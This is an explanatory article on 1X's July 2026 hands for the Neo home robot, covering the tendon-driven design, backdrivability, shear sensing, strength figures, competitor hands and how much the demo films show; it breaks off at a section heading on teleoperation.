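# The July 2026 demonstration of new hands for 1X's Neo humanoid robot

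## What 1X announced, and the robot the hands belong to

On 9 July 2026 the robotics company 1X published the specifications of new hands for Neo, its humanoid robot for the home, along with short films of the hands at work. Motors in Neo's forearms pull cords that bend and straighten the fingers, and sensors in the skin of the hand measure touch. The announcement, *NEO's Hands* (2026), lists thirteen things that Neo can do with the hands, including building with LEGO, picking up single screws, screwing in a light bulb, zipping a jacket, sorting grapes by colour, pouring tea from a kettle, plugging in a USB-C charger and holding a wine glass. 1X ends the list with "and infinitely more", and claims that the hands "match or exceed human performance in fine manipulation".

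Press coverage followed within days. Wired magazine had an early look and called the fingers "freaky fast", and The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) repeated the phrase on 10 July. The same day, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk*, for Digital Trends, that the impressive hardware still needs reliable autonomy before Neo can handle everyday chores. On 14 July, 钟 (2026), in the Chinese-language *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relayed Wired's report that engineers had pre-programmed some of the filmed movements or steered them by remote control. Ulanoff (2026) covered the hands for TechRadar on 16 July in *Neo robot hands breakthrough can build LEGOs, unzip jackets*, with a headline that mentions LEGO, a jacket and a bag of Funyuns, an American snack, though the snack bag is not on 1X's written list.

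Ulanoff's article also carries the label "Neo Beta hands", which is misleading because Neo Beta was an earlier prototype, unveiled by 1X on 30 August 2024. Neo Gamma came next, followed by the robot now on sale, which 1X calls simply Neo. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch text of 28 October 2025, names both Beta and Gamma as models that Neo succeeds. 1X wrote in July that the new hands "will ship on every NEO", and *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, in the design magazine Dezeen, describes them as the final version, meant for the first Neo that households will receive.

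### The company and the robot

1X began in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, an investor named Løken wanted to fund a robotics company and approached Bernt Børnich, now 1X's chief executive, and two others, Nguyen and Sundell. In its first years Halodi worked mostly on motors and cable-driven joints that would be safe near people, and the new hands build on that work. EVE, its first robot to find customers, had two arms on a wheeled base and was deployed in factories and some commercial buildings from 2022, according to *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026) by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. From 2023 the company shifted its focus to homes and to a robot with legs.

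It changed its name in the same year, and its headquarters are now in Palo Alto, California. The company raised $23.5 million in 2023 in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund, and another $100 million in January 2024. 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026) repeats a report that 1X tried to raise $1 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $10 billion but got less than half of the money it sought. In August 2026 The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank was negotiating for control of the company at a valuation of about $6 billion. Neither side had announced a deal at the time, and none appears to have followed.

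Neo is about as tall as an average adult and weighs less than half as much. The figures below are 1X's own, from its order page, *NEO*, as of October 2025.

| Property | 1X's figure |
|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 6 in (about 168 cm) |
| Weight | 66 lb (30 kg) |
| Heaviest load it can lift | 154 lb (70 kg) |
| Heaviest load it can carry | 55 lb (25 kg) |
| Load for one arm | 18 lb (8 kg) |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s |
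| Battery | 842 watt-hours, for about 4 hours |
| Charging | 6 minutes for each hour of running |

Some coverage gives Neo's weight as 70 kilograms, but that is the load it can lift. Neo is light for safety as well as convenience, since a light robot does less damage when it bumps into someone or falls over. For the same reason, 1X covers its body in a soft polymer lattice and a knitted suit.

Neo costs $20,000 for early buyers, and 1X promises delivery in 2026, starting in the United States. Customers can instead subscribe for $499 a month, though 1X plans to ship those robots later. The subscription comes with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Forty months of rent roughly equals the purchase price. A refundable $200 deposit reserves a robot.

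1X intends Neo to do housework. Owners can give it a list of chores and a time to do them, or ask aloud. Jang and colleagues mention folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying rooms, and say Neo should manage simpler jobs from its first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night. Neo also has a built-in language model, so it can hold a conversation, keep a grocery list or look at the ingredients on a counter and suggest a dish. Apart from conversation, nearly all of these tasks require hands, so a robot that gripped badly would be of little use for chores like laundry, even if it walked well.

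### Why hands are hard for robots

Robots have gripped things in factories for decades. They can do it with very simple hands because, as The Next Web points out, the parts usually lie in exactly the same spot. Once engineers have arranged this, the gripper can close by the same distance with the same force each time, without needing to sense what it is holding.

Nobody arranges a kitchen this way. A wet drinking glass slips out of the fingers if they press too lightly and breaks if they press too hard. The right force depends on the weight of the glass, how much is in it, and how wet the outside is. A camera is not much help during the grip, because the glass is transparent and the fingers cover the places where they touch it. 1X says cameras are similarly limited with small, soft and half-hidden objects in general, and gives this as the reason for putting sensors in the skin. A shirt is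 difficult for a different reason, because it changes shape as soon as someone picks it up. A fork under the foam in a washing-up bowl has to be found by feel.

Homes also differ from one another. 华尔街见闻 gives the example of putting a cup in a cupboard. The cups, the cupboard doors, the way people stack things and the room left on the shelf all vary between households. A child may run in halfway through, or a pet may lie down in the way. A robot that has learned the task in one kitchen therefore still has more to learn before it can do it in others.

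1X blames simple grippers for much of the trouble. It argues that a two-fingered hand gives a programmer only three verbs to combine, "pick, place, push". The argument has some merit, since it is hard to see how two rigid fingers could hold a spray bottle and squeeze its trigger, or turn a screw over in the hand until it points the right way. But it is weaker than 1X suggests, because a good deal of housework is picking and placing, and a simple gripper may do well enough for putting toys in a box or plates in a rack. The Next Web mentions that some of 1X's competitors think a home robot should have neither fingers nor legs.

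More fingers let a robot hand do more, but they also make it harder to control. A program controlling a two-finger gripper has to decide little more than how far and how hard to close it. Neo's fingers and palm have 22 motor-driven movements, and a program has to control all of them together, adjusting them repeatedly as the object shifts in the grasp.

### Terms

Engineers describe a hand by its *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways its joints can move. A cupboard door has one, because it only swings on its hinges. A wrist has three, because it can bend up and down, tilt from side to side and, together with the forearm, roll, as when someone pours from a kettle. 1X counts 25 in each of Neo's new hands, 22 in the fingers and palm and three at the wrist. In October 2025 it had already listed 22 per hand and seven per arm, so some of the increase from 22 to 25 may come from counting the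 wrist as part of the hand.

1X describes all 22 degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm as fully actuated, meaning that motors drive every one of them. In some other robot hands, springs open the fingers, or a fingertip curls only because the joint below it does. Such fingers can close round a mug well, but they are worse at jobs in which one finger must move independently, such as pulling the trigger of a spray bottle while the rest of the hand holds its neck.

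The remaining terms describe what controls the robot's movements. *Autonomy* means that the robot chooses and makes its own movements, with no person steering and no fixed script. If the owner calls "get the door" and Neo finds the door, takes hold of the handle and opens it, Neo has acted autonomously. A washing machine also runs with nobody at the controls, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because it follows a fixed programme. Engineers can likewise record finger movements and have a robot hand replay them. The replay will look skilful as long as the object is exactly where it was during the recording.

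*Teleoperation* is control by a person at a distance, usually with a headset and hand controllers. If Neo cannot fold a fitted sheet on its own, a member of 1X's staff can put on a headset, look at the bedroom through Neo's cameras and guide the robot's arms through the job. 1X sells this service as Expert Mode, which owners book for a set time. Owners can also pilot Neo themselves from elsewhere, with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. A person standing in the bedroom may not be able to tell whether Neo is folding the sheet alone or under guidance.

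In robotics, a *policy* is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. As Neo moves a towel into a basket, the policy repeatedly takes in the camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small motion of the arms and fingers. Engineers train the policy on examples instead of programming each motion. Many of the examples come from people teleoperating robots, which is why 1X describes Expert Mode as a way for Neo to learn as well as get the laundry done. On its October 2025 order page, 1X names its own model, Redwood AI, and promises early owners "basic autonomy" that will grow with later updates.

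### Three questions about a capable hand

Børnich said in the July announcement that Neo is now able to do what people use their hands for "every day". That statement combines claims about what the hand can physically do, what the robot can do by itself, and what it does reliably in a home. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a robot can do very well on one and badly on the others.

Whether the hand can physically hold the wine glass depends on its joints, motors and sensors. A film is good evidence of this even if a person was steering throughout, since no operator can make a hand do what its mechanism does not allow. Whether Neo can pick the glass out of a crowded drying rack by itself depends on the policy, and a film is evidence of that only if viewers know that nobody was steering and that Neo was not replaying recorded movements. Judging whether Neo can be trusted with the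 glasses requires knowing how many it put away in a month, in how many different kitchens, how many it broke, and how often someone had to step in. Even an honest film of a single success cannot provide those figures.

Neo was physically able to do some household tasks before it had the new hands. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried out the robot in the autumn of 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously, Merritt reports, and relied on a person's skill instead.

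1X itself says the hands remove the "hardware ceiling" and leave data as the only barrier to what Neo can do. By that account, the robot's policies still have to learn most of what the fingers now allow, which is far short of Børnich's "every day". There was also no evidence in July of Neo's reliability in customers' homes, because no customer had one. 凤凰网 reported on 27 August that 1X had still not delivered a Neo to a consumer.

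## How the hand works, and what its published figures mean

When Neo squeezes a sponge, a motor in its forearm pulls in a polymer cord, which runs through the wrist and along the finger to the joint it bends. Engineers call the cord a tendon and the arrangement a tendon drive. The tendon pulls slightly off the joint's axis, so the joint turns and the fingertip presses into the sponge.

The forces along this path depend on leverage. If the cord pulls 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis and the fingertip is 9 centimetres from it, the cord has to carry nine times the force that reaches the fingertip. 1X publishes neither distance, but both suit a hand of human size. With these distances, a 90-newton pull on the cord produces a torque, or turning force, of 0.9 newton-metres (Nm) at the knuckle, and the fingertip presses with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of milk.

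Human hands have a similar layout. More than 30 muscles move the hand, and the largest are outside it, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri et al., 2025), a comparison of human and robotic hands. In a robot, putting the motors in the forearm keeps the fingers thin and light and leaves room for stronger motors. This design predates Neo. Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA sent to the International Space Station, had 16 finger motors and two wrist motors in its forearm. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of the field, Pei (2026) calls Robonaut 2 the template for today's humanoid hands with motors in the forearm.

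Running cords through the wrist is awkward because bending it slightly lengthens or shortens each cord's path. The fingers would curl or open by themselves unless the motors compensated. Tesla has designed a cord route that limits this effect for its Optimus robot, according to patent analyses that Pei cites. 1X says only that its tendons pass through the wrist.

Cords also cannot push, so if one cord closes a finger, a spring or another cord has to open it. Fabisch and colleagues describe several arrangements that avoid springs. The one with the most cords has two for each joint, one on either side, like the muscles that bend and straighten an elbow. Another, which Robonaut 2 used in its main fingers, needs only one more cord than there are joints. 1X has not published how many motors or cords drive the 22 movements of Neo's fingers and palm.

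### How a push on the finger reaches the motor

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so designers usually put gears between the motor and the joint to trade speed for torque. At a gear ratio of 100:1, the motor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets up to a hundred times the motor's torque. 1X says Neo's ratios are about 5:1 to 15:1, and that 100:1 and 200:1 are common in other hands. In a tendon drive, the cord can provide some of the ratio. A cord that winds on a spool with a 2-millimetre radius and pulls 10 millimetres from the joint's axis gives 5:1 without gears.

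1X chose low gear ratios because they make the finger easier to move by pushing on it from outside. The push travels back along the cord and has to spin the motor. If the gear ratio is N and the motor's inertia (its resistance to a change of speed) is J, a push that accelerates the joint at a rate *a* has to accelerate the motor at N × *a*, because the motor turns N times as far. This takes a torque of J × N × *a* at the motor. The gearing multiplies that torque by N on its way to the finger, so the push has to overcome N² × J × *a*.

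The motor's inertia at the joint therefore grows with the square of the gear ratio. A plausible rotor inertia for a small motor is one millionth of a kilogram-metre squared. In the 9-centimetre finger from before, that motor adds the equivalent of about 12 grams at the fingertip with a 10:1 gear ratio, and about 1.2 kilograms with a 100:1 ratio. A child's hand caught between the 100:1 finger and a table edge would have to push that extra 1.2 kilograms aside.

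This comparison somewhat overstates 1X's advantage. A hand with high gear ratios can use smaller motors, which have less inertia, so the difference between two finished hands is less than a hundredfold.

Friction adds to the difference, though it grows only in proportion to the gear ratio. If the same motor needs half a thousandth of a newton-metre to start turning, a 10:1 finger will yield to a push of about 0.06 newtons, the weight of a grape, and any lighter push will leave the motor still. The threshold rises to almost 0.6 newtons at 100:1, the weight of an egg, and to twice that at 200:1. The gears add friction of their own, since a high ratio usually needs several stages and every stage rubs.

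A joint is backdrivable if an outside push can move it and turn its motor. Neo's finger joints are backdrivable, so the fingers can give way when they hit a cupboard door, and the hand can measure force without a sensor at the fingertip. An electric motor's torque is almost proportional to its current, so Neo's controller can calculate the force on a finger from the current, the gear ratio and the distances involved. It can also set the current to produce a chosen force and let the finger move until the object resists with equal force. This method, called force control, suits handling a sponge or a peach much better than closing the fingers to a given width.

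1X's claim that a finger "reports exactly how hard you pushed" is too strong. Before the new hands appeared, 1X listed a torque accuracy of 2% for its Tendon Drive, without saying 2% of what. If the figure applies to the hands and means 2% of peak torque, the error would be about 0.05 Nm at the knuckle, or more than half a newton at the fingertip. That is accurate enough for turning a door handle but poor for picking up a raspberry. The same list gives "backdrivability" as 95%, also without defining it.

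1X also says that most robot hands cannot feel through their joints. That is true of many hands, but not all. The Dexterous Hand from London's Shadow Robot has gauges that measure the tension in its cables, from which its controller can infer the pressure at the fingers, according to Ingenia's *Hands as machines*. Pei lists newer hands with small motors inside the fingers or palm and very little gearing, some of them backdrivable. Low gearing is a sound engineering choice, and several of 1X's competitors have made it too.

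### What low gearing and cords cost

The lower the gear ratio, the more torque the motor itself must produce. To reach 1X's stated peak of 2.6 Nm at a knuckle, ignoring losses, a 10:1 drive needs 0.26 Nm from its motor, while a 100:1 drive needs only 0.026 Nm. Producing ten times the torque with the same motor takes ten times the current, and heat grows with the square of the current, so the motor would have to shed a hundred times as much heat. Larger motors reduce the problem but do not fit in the fingers. Low gearing therefore more or less requires putting the motors in the forearm and using cords to connect them to the fingers.

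A cord that slides round a fixed guide loses tension to friction, and the loss depends on the angle of the bend and how slippery the surfaces are. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a right-angle bend reduces the tension by about 15%. Pulleys on bearings reduce it less, but 1X does not say where it uses fixed guides and where it uses pulleys.

The loss also makes force harder to measure, because friction always opposes the motion. Suppose the tension at the joint is 100 newtons and the cord makes one such bend. The motor has to pull with about 117 newtons while the finger is closing, but only about 85 newtons reach the motor while someone pushes the finger open. A controller that ignored friction would calculate two different forces for the same grip, and the error would change whenever the wrist bent and altered the cord's angle.

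Polymer cords also stretch under load, and they creep, slowly getting longer over weeks of use. Pei lists friction, creep and slack as standard drawbacks of tendon drives, along with the tensioning and calibration they require. Designers have found ways to manage these problems. ORCA, an open-source hand, has a ratchet to take up slack and calibrates itself. In another project that Pei describes, researchers trained a neural network to predict tendon forces, with errors within 3% of the motor's maximum force. The network helped the fingertip of a real tendon-driven finger follow its commanded path 50% better. 1X's earlier list includes continuous calibration by AI, which may be something similar, but it doesn't include any results.

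Cords also wear. *NEO Gets New Hands* (2026), an article on the humanoid robot trade site humanoid.guide, mentions their reputation for stretching, fraying and snapping, and 1X has responded with figures from its own cycle tests.

### What the skin adds

Motor current gives only one number for each joint, which cannot show where the contact is. A torque of 0.3 Nm at the knuckle could come from about 3 newtons at the fingertip or from 10 newtons pressing 3 centimetres from the knuckle. Readings from the finger's other joints narrow the possibilities, but they cannot distinguish a sharp edge from a flat surface, or one contact from two. Neo therefore also has sensors in its skin. According to 1X, those in the fingertips and other surfaces of the hand measure how hard something presses, where it presses, and the force along the surface, called shear.

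Pressure and location help with tasks like finding the edge of a towel or detecting that a screw has landed crosswise between two fingers. Shear matters most when the hand lifts something.

Imagine that Neo holds an empty 300-gram glass upright between a finger and the thumb. The glass weighs 2.94 newtons. Nothing supports it from below, so friction has to carry the whole weight, 1.47 newtons at each side. Friction can supply at most the squeezing force multiplied by the friction coefficient, a number that describes how well two surfaces grip each other. If the glass is dry and the coefficient is 0.5, each finger must squeeze with at least

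1.47 ÷ 0.5 = 2.94 newtons.

If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each finger needs

1.47 ÷ 0.2 = 7.35 newtons.

A hand that had learned to hold this glass with a 3-newton grip when it was dry would drop it when it was wet. Friction would support only 1.2 newtons of the weight, and the glass would slide about 3 centimetres in the first tenth of a second. Always squeezing hard would not solve the problem, because that grip could crush a paper cup.

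Shear sensors help the controller adjust the grip for both weight and friction. While the glass is still, the shear forces at the two fingertips add up to its weight. If someone pours in 250 millilitres of water, the shear at each finger rises from about 1.5 to 2.7 newtons, and the controller can tighten the grip as the glass fills, before it slips. The friction coefficient is harder to know in advance, since a wet glass and a dry one weigh almost the same. The controller has to detect the first small slip from a sudden change in shear and squeeze harder at once. For the full wet glass, it would have to reach about 13.5 newtons per finger.

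People do much the same. Receptors in the skin register shear and load, and the brain uses them to regulate grip, as Fabisch and colleagues describe. The finest of these receptors resolve details of about half a millimetre. 1X calls Neo's skin "high-resolution" but does not say how far apart the sensors are, how small a force they can detect, or how quickly the hand tightens its grip once a slip starts. For the wet glass, that response time matters more than any of the strength figures. Shear sensing is uncommon but not new. MIDAS, a university-built hand in Pei's survey, has 283 sensing points that each measure force in three directions, and its parts cost less than $3,000.

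### How strong and how accurate

1X gives peak torques of 3.5 Nm at the base of the thumb, 2.6 Nm at the knuckles and 17.75 Nm at the wrist. It also gives "distal flexion forces up to 45N", where distal means towards the fingertip. These figures come from 1X's own measurements, as do the gear ratios, the positioning accuracy and the description of the skin. In July, humanoid.guide noted that nobody had independently verified them, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a test since.

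Dividing the knuckle's 2.6 Nm by the 9 centimetres to the fingertip gives 29 newtons at the tip of a straight finger, enough to hold up about 3 kilograms. The thumb's 3.5 Nm over the 12 centimetres from its base to its tip also gives 29 newtons, so finger and thumb are well matched for a pinch.

1X's figure of 45 newtons is 50% higher, but the two figures could both be right. Curling a finger brings its tip closer to the knuckle, and at a distance of 5.8 centimetres the same torque produces 45 newtons. 1X does not specify the finger's pose, but its figure probably describes a bent finger or a force measured short of the tip.

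Peak figures also don't include how long the hand can sustain them. In its earlier list for the Tendon Drive, 1X defined peak load as three times the nominal load. If the hands follow the same rule, a knuckle's nominal torque would be a little under 0.9 Nm and a straight finger's nominal force a little under 10 newtons. That would be enough to hold the empty wet glass comfortably. Pinching the full one between two fingers would take 13.5 newtons, which is more than the nominal force, so Neo would do better to wrap its whole hand around it.

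Measured human strength is much higher. Fabisch and colleagues cite grip forces of up to 662 newtons, recorded with a dynamometer, which measures how hard a person squeezes its handle. That figure is for men aged 25 to 29 at the 90th percentile, so most adults have a weaker grip. 1X has not published a grip force for Neo, but its knuckle torque allows a rough estimate. If four fingers pressed on the handle 5 centimetres from the knuckle, each would contribute 52 newtons, for a total of about 210 newtons, a little under a third of the human figure. A handle closer to the knuckles would give a higher reading.

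| Comparison | Force | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dry 300 g glass, each finger | 3 N | Friction coefficient 0.5 |
| Wet 300 g glass, each finger | 7 N | Friction coefficient 0.2 |
| Neo, one straight finger, peak | 29 N | 2.6 Nm over 9 cm |
| Neo, one finger, peak | 45 N | 1X's figure, pose not stated |
| Neo, four fingers on a handle, peak | about 210 N | 2.6 Nm over 5 cm, four times |
| Strong young man's grip | 662 N | Dynamometer reading |

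This is hard to reconcile with Børnich's statement that 1X built the hands to match or surpass people "across every dimension that matters". The same announcement opens with a more careful claim of "near human-level" strength. The difference hardly matters for most housework, because few chores need a grip of 600 newtons, but it could matter for opening a stuck jam jar or wringing out a floor cloth.

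Neo's fingers are strong compared with other robots' fingers, but not exceptional. Pei reports fingertip forces of about 22 newtons for Robonaut 2 and 34 newtons for DexCo, a university hand that uses fluid instead of cords.

With 17.75 Nm of torque, the wrist could hold 8 kilograms, the most 1X says one arm can lift, up to 22 centimetres away. A 2-kilogram saucepan with its centre 25 centimetres away needs only about 5 Nm. 1X does not say which of the wrist's three movements the 17.75 Nm figure describes, and a human wrist, at least, is stronger in some directions than in others.

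The remaining headline figure is a positioning accuracy of ±0.2 millimetres. At the end of a 9-centimetre finger, 0.2 millimetres corresponds to about an eighth of a degree at the knuckle, or 0.02 millimetres of cord movement. A polymer cord stretches much more than that under load, so a controller that only counted the motor's turns could hardly reach this accuracy. The controller would also need to measure the angle at the joint or correct for the stretch. 1X says that every joint is "closed-loop", meaning that the controller checks the joint's actual position and corrects it, which would explain the figure. 1X does not say where the position sensors are.

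It is also unclear whether the figure refers to accuracy, which is how close the finger gets to a commanded point, or repeatability, which is how closely it returns to the same point each time. A finger that always stops 1 millimetre too far left is repeatable but inaccurate. 1X's earlier list gave the Tendon Drive an accuracy of 1 millimetre and a repeatability of 0.1 millimetres. If July's figure is an accuracy in the same sense, it is five times better. If it is a repeatability, it is worse than before, and much worse than the 0.03 millimetres that Pei reports for DexCo.

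To plug in a charger, Neo needs more than fingertips that are accurate relative to its palm. Its long arm adds position errors, and its cameras have to locate the socket. People also have imprecise arms, and they compensate by touching the plug to the surface and feeling their way in. A hand with force control can try the same approach, so small position errors matter less than they do for a factory robot.

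### Why 1X counts 25 joints

Jang and colleagues advertised 22 degrees of freedom for the hand in October 2025, and the July figure was 25. Counting the wrist as part of the hand could explain the whole increase. Fabisch and colleagues count seven degrees of freedom in a human arm, with three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist. If the seven that 1X listed for each of Neo's arms are divided the same way, 1X may only have moved the wrist's three from the arm's total to the hand's, leaving the combined total at 29.

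The more important changes became public in the month before the announcement. On 1 June 2026, John Koetsier wrote in Forbes that the hands in Neo's existing videos were "not the hands that will ship". He had interviewed Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, who showed him a private video of the new hands. 1X had not yet fitted them to the robot at the time of the interview, according to humanoid.guide's *1X details Neo robot hands ahead of consumer humanoid launch*.

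Sleeper argued that many hands advertised with 22 degrees of freedom reach that number by counting unpowered or spring-opened joints. Neo's new hand drives every joint in both directions and tracks its position throughout, according to Koetsier's *This Robot Might Have The Best Hands Of Any Humanoid Ever*. The position of spring-opened fingers is known mainly when they are fully open, so a hand that uses them tends to rest with all its fingers stiffly straight. In Koetsier's full transcript, *Neo humanoid robot*, Sleeper recalls asking a colleague in his first days at 1X how much longer they would have to look at hands like that, which suggests that Neo's older hands had springs too. He said the new hands finally have a natural shape at rest.

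The advertised number stayed at 22 between October and July, although the hand changed. Only the July advertisement specifies how many of the 22 have motors working in both directions.

Neo's 25 degrees of freedom and the human hand's 27 are counted differently, though press reports have also compared them. 爱范儿's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026), for instance, concludes that Neo has come quite close to a person. One common version of the 27 comes from a paper quoted in an answer on Biology Stack Exchange. The paper gives each of the four fingers four degrees of freedom and the thumb five, which makes 21, and then adds six for "the rotation and translation of the wrist". Three of the six are the wrist's own movements. The other three are the position of the whole hand in space (up or down, left or right, forward or back), which the arm provides and 1X does not count for Neo.

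Without them, the human figure is 24, one fewer than Neo's. That doesn't make Neo's hand more mobile than a person's, because researchers' counts for the human hand also vary. *System-Level Design and Integration of Dexterous Robotic Hands for Complex Manipulation* gives about 20 for the fingers and palm. *A Biomimetic Four-Chamber Soft Actuator for Human-like Dexterous Manipulation* gives 23, because it includes the small joints that let the palm fold on the side of the ring and little fingers. Fabisch and colleagues give at least 20 for the fingers alone and cite a model with 24. Another review, *Critical review on the relationship between design variables and performance*, gives 26, with 20 in the hand and six at the wrist. On a like-for-like count, Neo's 22 falls in the middle of the human range.

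People can't move all these joints separately. Bending the ring finger usually moves the fingers next to it, and few people can bend the outermost joint of a finger alone. Neo may have more independent control of these joints than a person does, though household chores don't seem to need it.

The phone and car maker Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures to work out how many joints are worth having, Pei reports. It found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15 to 38% more stable grasps on average than hands with 6 to 15, and that adding joints beyond 23 made little difference. Xiaomi has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells robots and has a 21-joint hand, and factory work is not housework. Still, the result suggests that Neo has about as many finger joints as it can use. The three joints at the wrist may be just as valuable. Fabisch and colleagues cite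 research on artificial hands in which a flexible wrist mattered more than nimble fingers, since people with a stiff wrist have to compensate by moving the arm and trunk.

### Other makers' hands

Sleeper doubted that any other American humanoid had 22 driven joints in its hand, but said that Chinese companies' robots might. Chinese hands do have 22, or close to it. According to Pei, the leading designs are converging on 20 to 22, and one hand with 22, the Dex5-S, sells for about $6,500. The table compares Neo with four of its best-known competitors.

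| Hand | Driven movements | Motors | Touch and other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | 22, or 25 with the wrist | In the forearm, with cords | Pressure, location and shear; up to 45 N | 1X |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20, for 24 joints | 20 in the forearm, with cables | Fingertip pressure and cable tension; holds 5 kg | Ingenia |
| AGILINK OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 20 | No figure | Camera-based touch sensors in the fingertips | humanoid.guide |
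| Wuji Hand 2 | 20 in the first Wuji Hand | Direct drive, without cords | First version weighs under 600 g | humanoid.guide, Pei |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | 22 | 25 in the forearm, with cords | No figure | Pei |

The Shadow hand has 24 joints but only 20 motors, because the outermost joint of each finger follows the one below it. The number of motors is the better figure to compare with Neo's driven joints. Shadow Robot's *Ranges*, which documents a lighter version of the hand, lists four joints but three degrees of freedom for each finger. Shadow's designers could have driven the last joint separately but chose not to, because most people don't move theirs separately either.

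Unlike 1X, Wuji uses direct drive, which puts a small motor in the hand for each joint. This leaves no cords to stretch and gives the controller a simple relation between motor and joint. But Pei notes that the motors run hot and each finger has limited force. Neither approach is clearly better for a home, where a robot needs both a light touch and enough strength to lift a casserole dish.

Tesla's hand is the closest to Neo's in design, but its details are the least certain. Dezeen reported in July that Tesla had also moved the motors into the forearm for its newest version, but had not yet demonstrated the hand in public. Pei's November figures for it rest on analyses of patents, which describe what a company might build.

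humanoid.guide concluded that no single number on 1X's list was unprecedented and that the combination was rare: force control at every joint, shear sensing, waterproofing and a production line. Price belongs on that list as well. A Shadow hand costs more than $100,000, according to Pei, and together with its forearm it weighs 4.3 kilograms, so a pair would account for more than a quarter of Neo's entire weight. 1X is asking $20,000 for a whole robot with two hands.

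## What the films show and what they leave out

The films that 1X released on 9 July were the public's first look at the new hands handling objects. They show all or most of the thirteen tasks on 1X's written list, and press accounts describe others. In *Neo's amazing new hands*, a video commentary recorded about twenty minutes after the release, Koetsier describes Neo picking grapes off the stem, plugging in its own charging cord and lifting a 20-pound weight. A picture in eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* (2026) shows the hands using an Xbox joystick. 1X also mentions shots of a handshake, of the hand holding paper origami, and of fingers yielding to a slap, a hammer and a closing drawer.

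| Filmed or listed task | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Picking up single screws, and coins from a wallet | Precise fingertips |
| Building with LEGO, plugging in a USB-C charger | Alignment, then a controlled push |
| Turning a light bulb, a screwdriver or a loose object | Fingers that move separately and take over the grip from each other |
| Working a jacket zip | A small pinch under a sideways load, and two hands together |
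| Opening a snack bag | A strong pinch on a slippery surface, then a sudden drop in force |
| Handling grapes, origami or a wine glass | Light, steady force |
| Pouring tea | Wrist control while the kettle gets lighter |
| Spraying and wiping | One finger on a trigger, then even pressure |
| Catching a soft ball | Speed |
| Sign language | Separate finger movement, with no contact |
| Lifting a 20-pound weight | Strength |
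| Taking a slap or a hammer blow | Fingers that give way |

The 20-pound weight is 2 pounds more than 1X's order page allowed for one arm in October 2025. Neo may have used both arms, or 1X may have exceeded the rating for a short lift.

### LEGO, a zip and a snack bag

To add a LEGO brick to a model, Neo has to hold it with the studs facing up and keep its fingers clear of the bottom edge. It then lowers the brick onto the studs below, which are 8 millimetres apart. The brick must line up with them in both directions, without any twist. A brick with two rows of four studs is about 32 millimetres long, so a twist of one degree puts each end almost 0.3 millimetres out of line, more than the ±0.2 millimetre positioning accuracy that 1X gives for the hand. Slightly flexible fingers can help because they let the studs guide the brick into place.

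The last step is to push straight down while something holds the model still. A push near one end tips the brick. When the brick slides fully into place, it drops nearly 2 millimetres. A hand that tracks its joints can detect the drop and stop pushing before it breaks the model.

The task therefore combines precise positioning with force control. humanoid.guide writes that LEGO "quietly demands force control and touch", which would be true in a child's bedroom. In a studio, however, engineers could fix the base to a table, put the brick in the same spot every time and have the hand replay a recorded motion, much as factory robots insert parts. The clip is good evidence that Neo's fingers can place a brick and press hard enough, but poor evidence that Neo used touch sensing to do so.

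Accounts differ on whether the hands zipped or unzipped the jacket. 1X wrote "zip a jacket", Ulanoff's headline uses "unzip jackets", and Koetsier wrote "zip up or down". eWeek captions one of 1X's stills as a hand opening a jacket zipper, though its article refers to zipped clothing. humanoid.guide's caption has the hands "operating a zipper". The stills show a robot hand at a zip, but not which way the slider was moving.

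Whether Neo opened or closed the zip matters because closing an open jacket starts with the hardest step, fitting the thin pin at the bottom of one side into the slider on the other. Opening a jacket doesn't require this step, and neither does pulling up a zip whose sides are already joined. Neither 1X nor Koetsier mentions the pin, so the safest conclusion is that Neo moved a slider along a zip.

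Even that is fairly hard. The tab usually lies flat against the cloth, and Neo has to work a fingertip behind it before it can pinch. The other hand has to hold the cloth at the end the slider is moving away from, or the whole jacket moves with the tab. Friction acts on both faces of the tab, so with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a 5-newton pull needs a 5-newton squeeze. If the lining catches in the slider, the tab takes more force to pull and starts to slip through the fingers. Pulling harder usually makes the jam worse, so a person backs the slider up and tries again.

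humanoid.guide considers the zip the place where slip detection "earns its keep". That is true if Neo's controller was using its shear sensors. A remote operator could have managed without them by watching the tab through Neo's cameras.

The snack bag needs a stronger grip. Neo has to pinch a fold of the film on each side, near the top seal, and pull the two sides apart without crushing what is inside. Suppose the seal gives way at a pull of 15 newtons and the film is slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Each pinch then needs

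15 ÷ (2 × 0.3) = 25 newtons,

which is close to the 29 newtons that a straight finger can produce at its peak.

Then the seal opens and the resistance disappears. If each hand, with the part of the arm that moves with it, has a mass of 1.5 kilograms, a 15-newton pull will move it 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. That is enough to split the bag down the side and scatter the snacks. Force control can be a disadvantage here, because a hand that keeps pulling with constant force speeds up as soon as the bag opens, while a stiff hand moving at a set speed would continue at that speed. Neo's controller would have to limit how far the hands travel or cut the force almost at once. The bag is also the least well documented of the three tasks, and a headline about opening it does not establish that the contents stayed inside.

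### Who or what moved the robot

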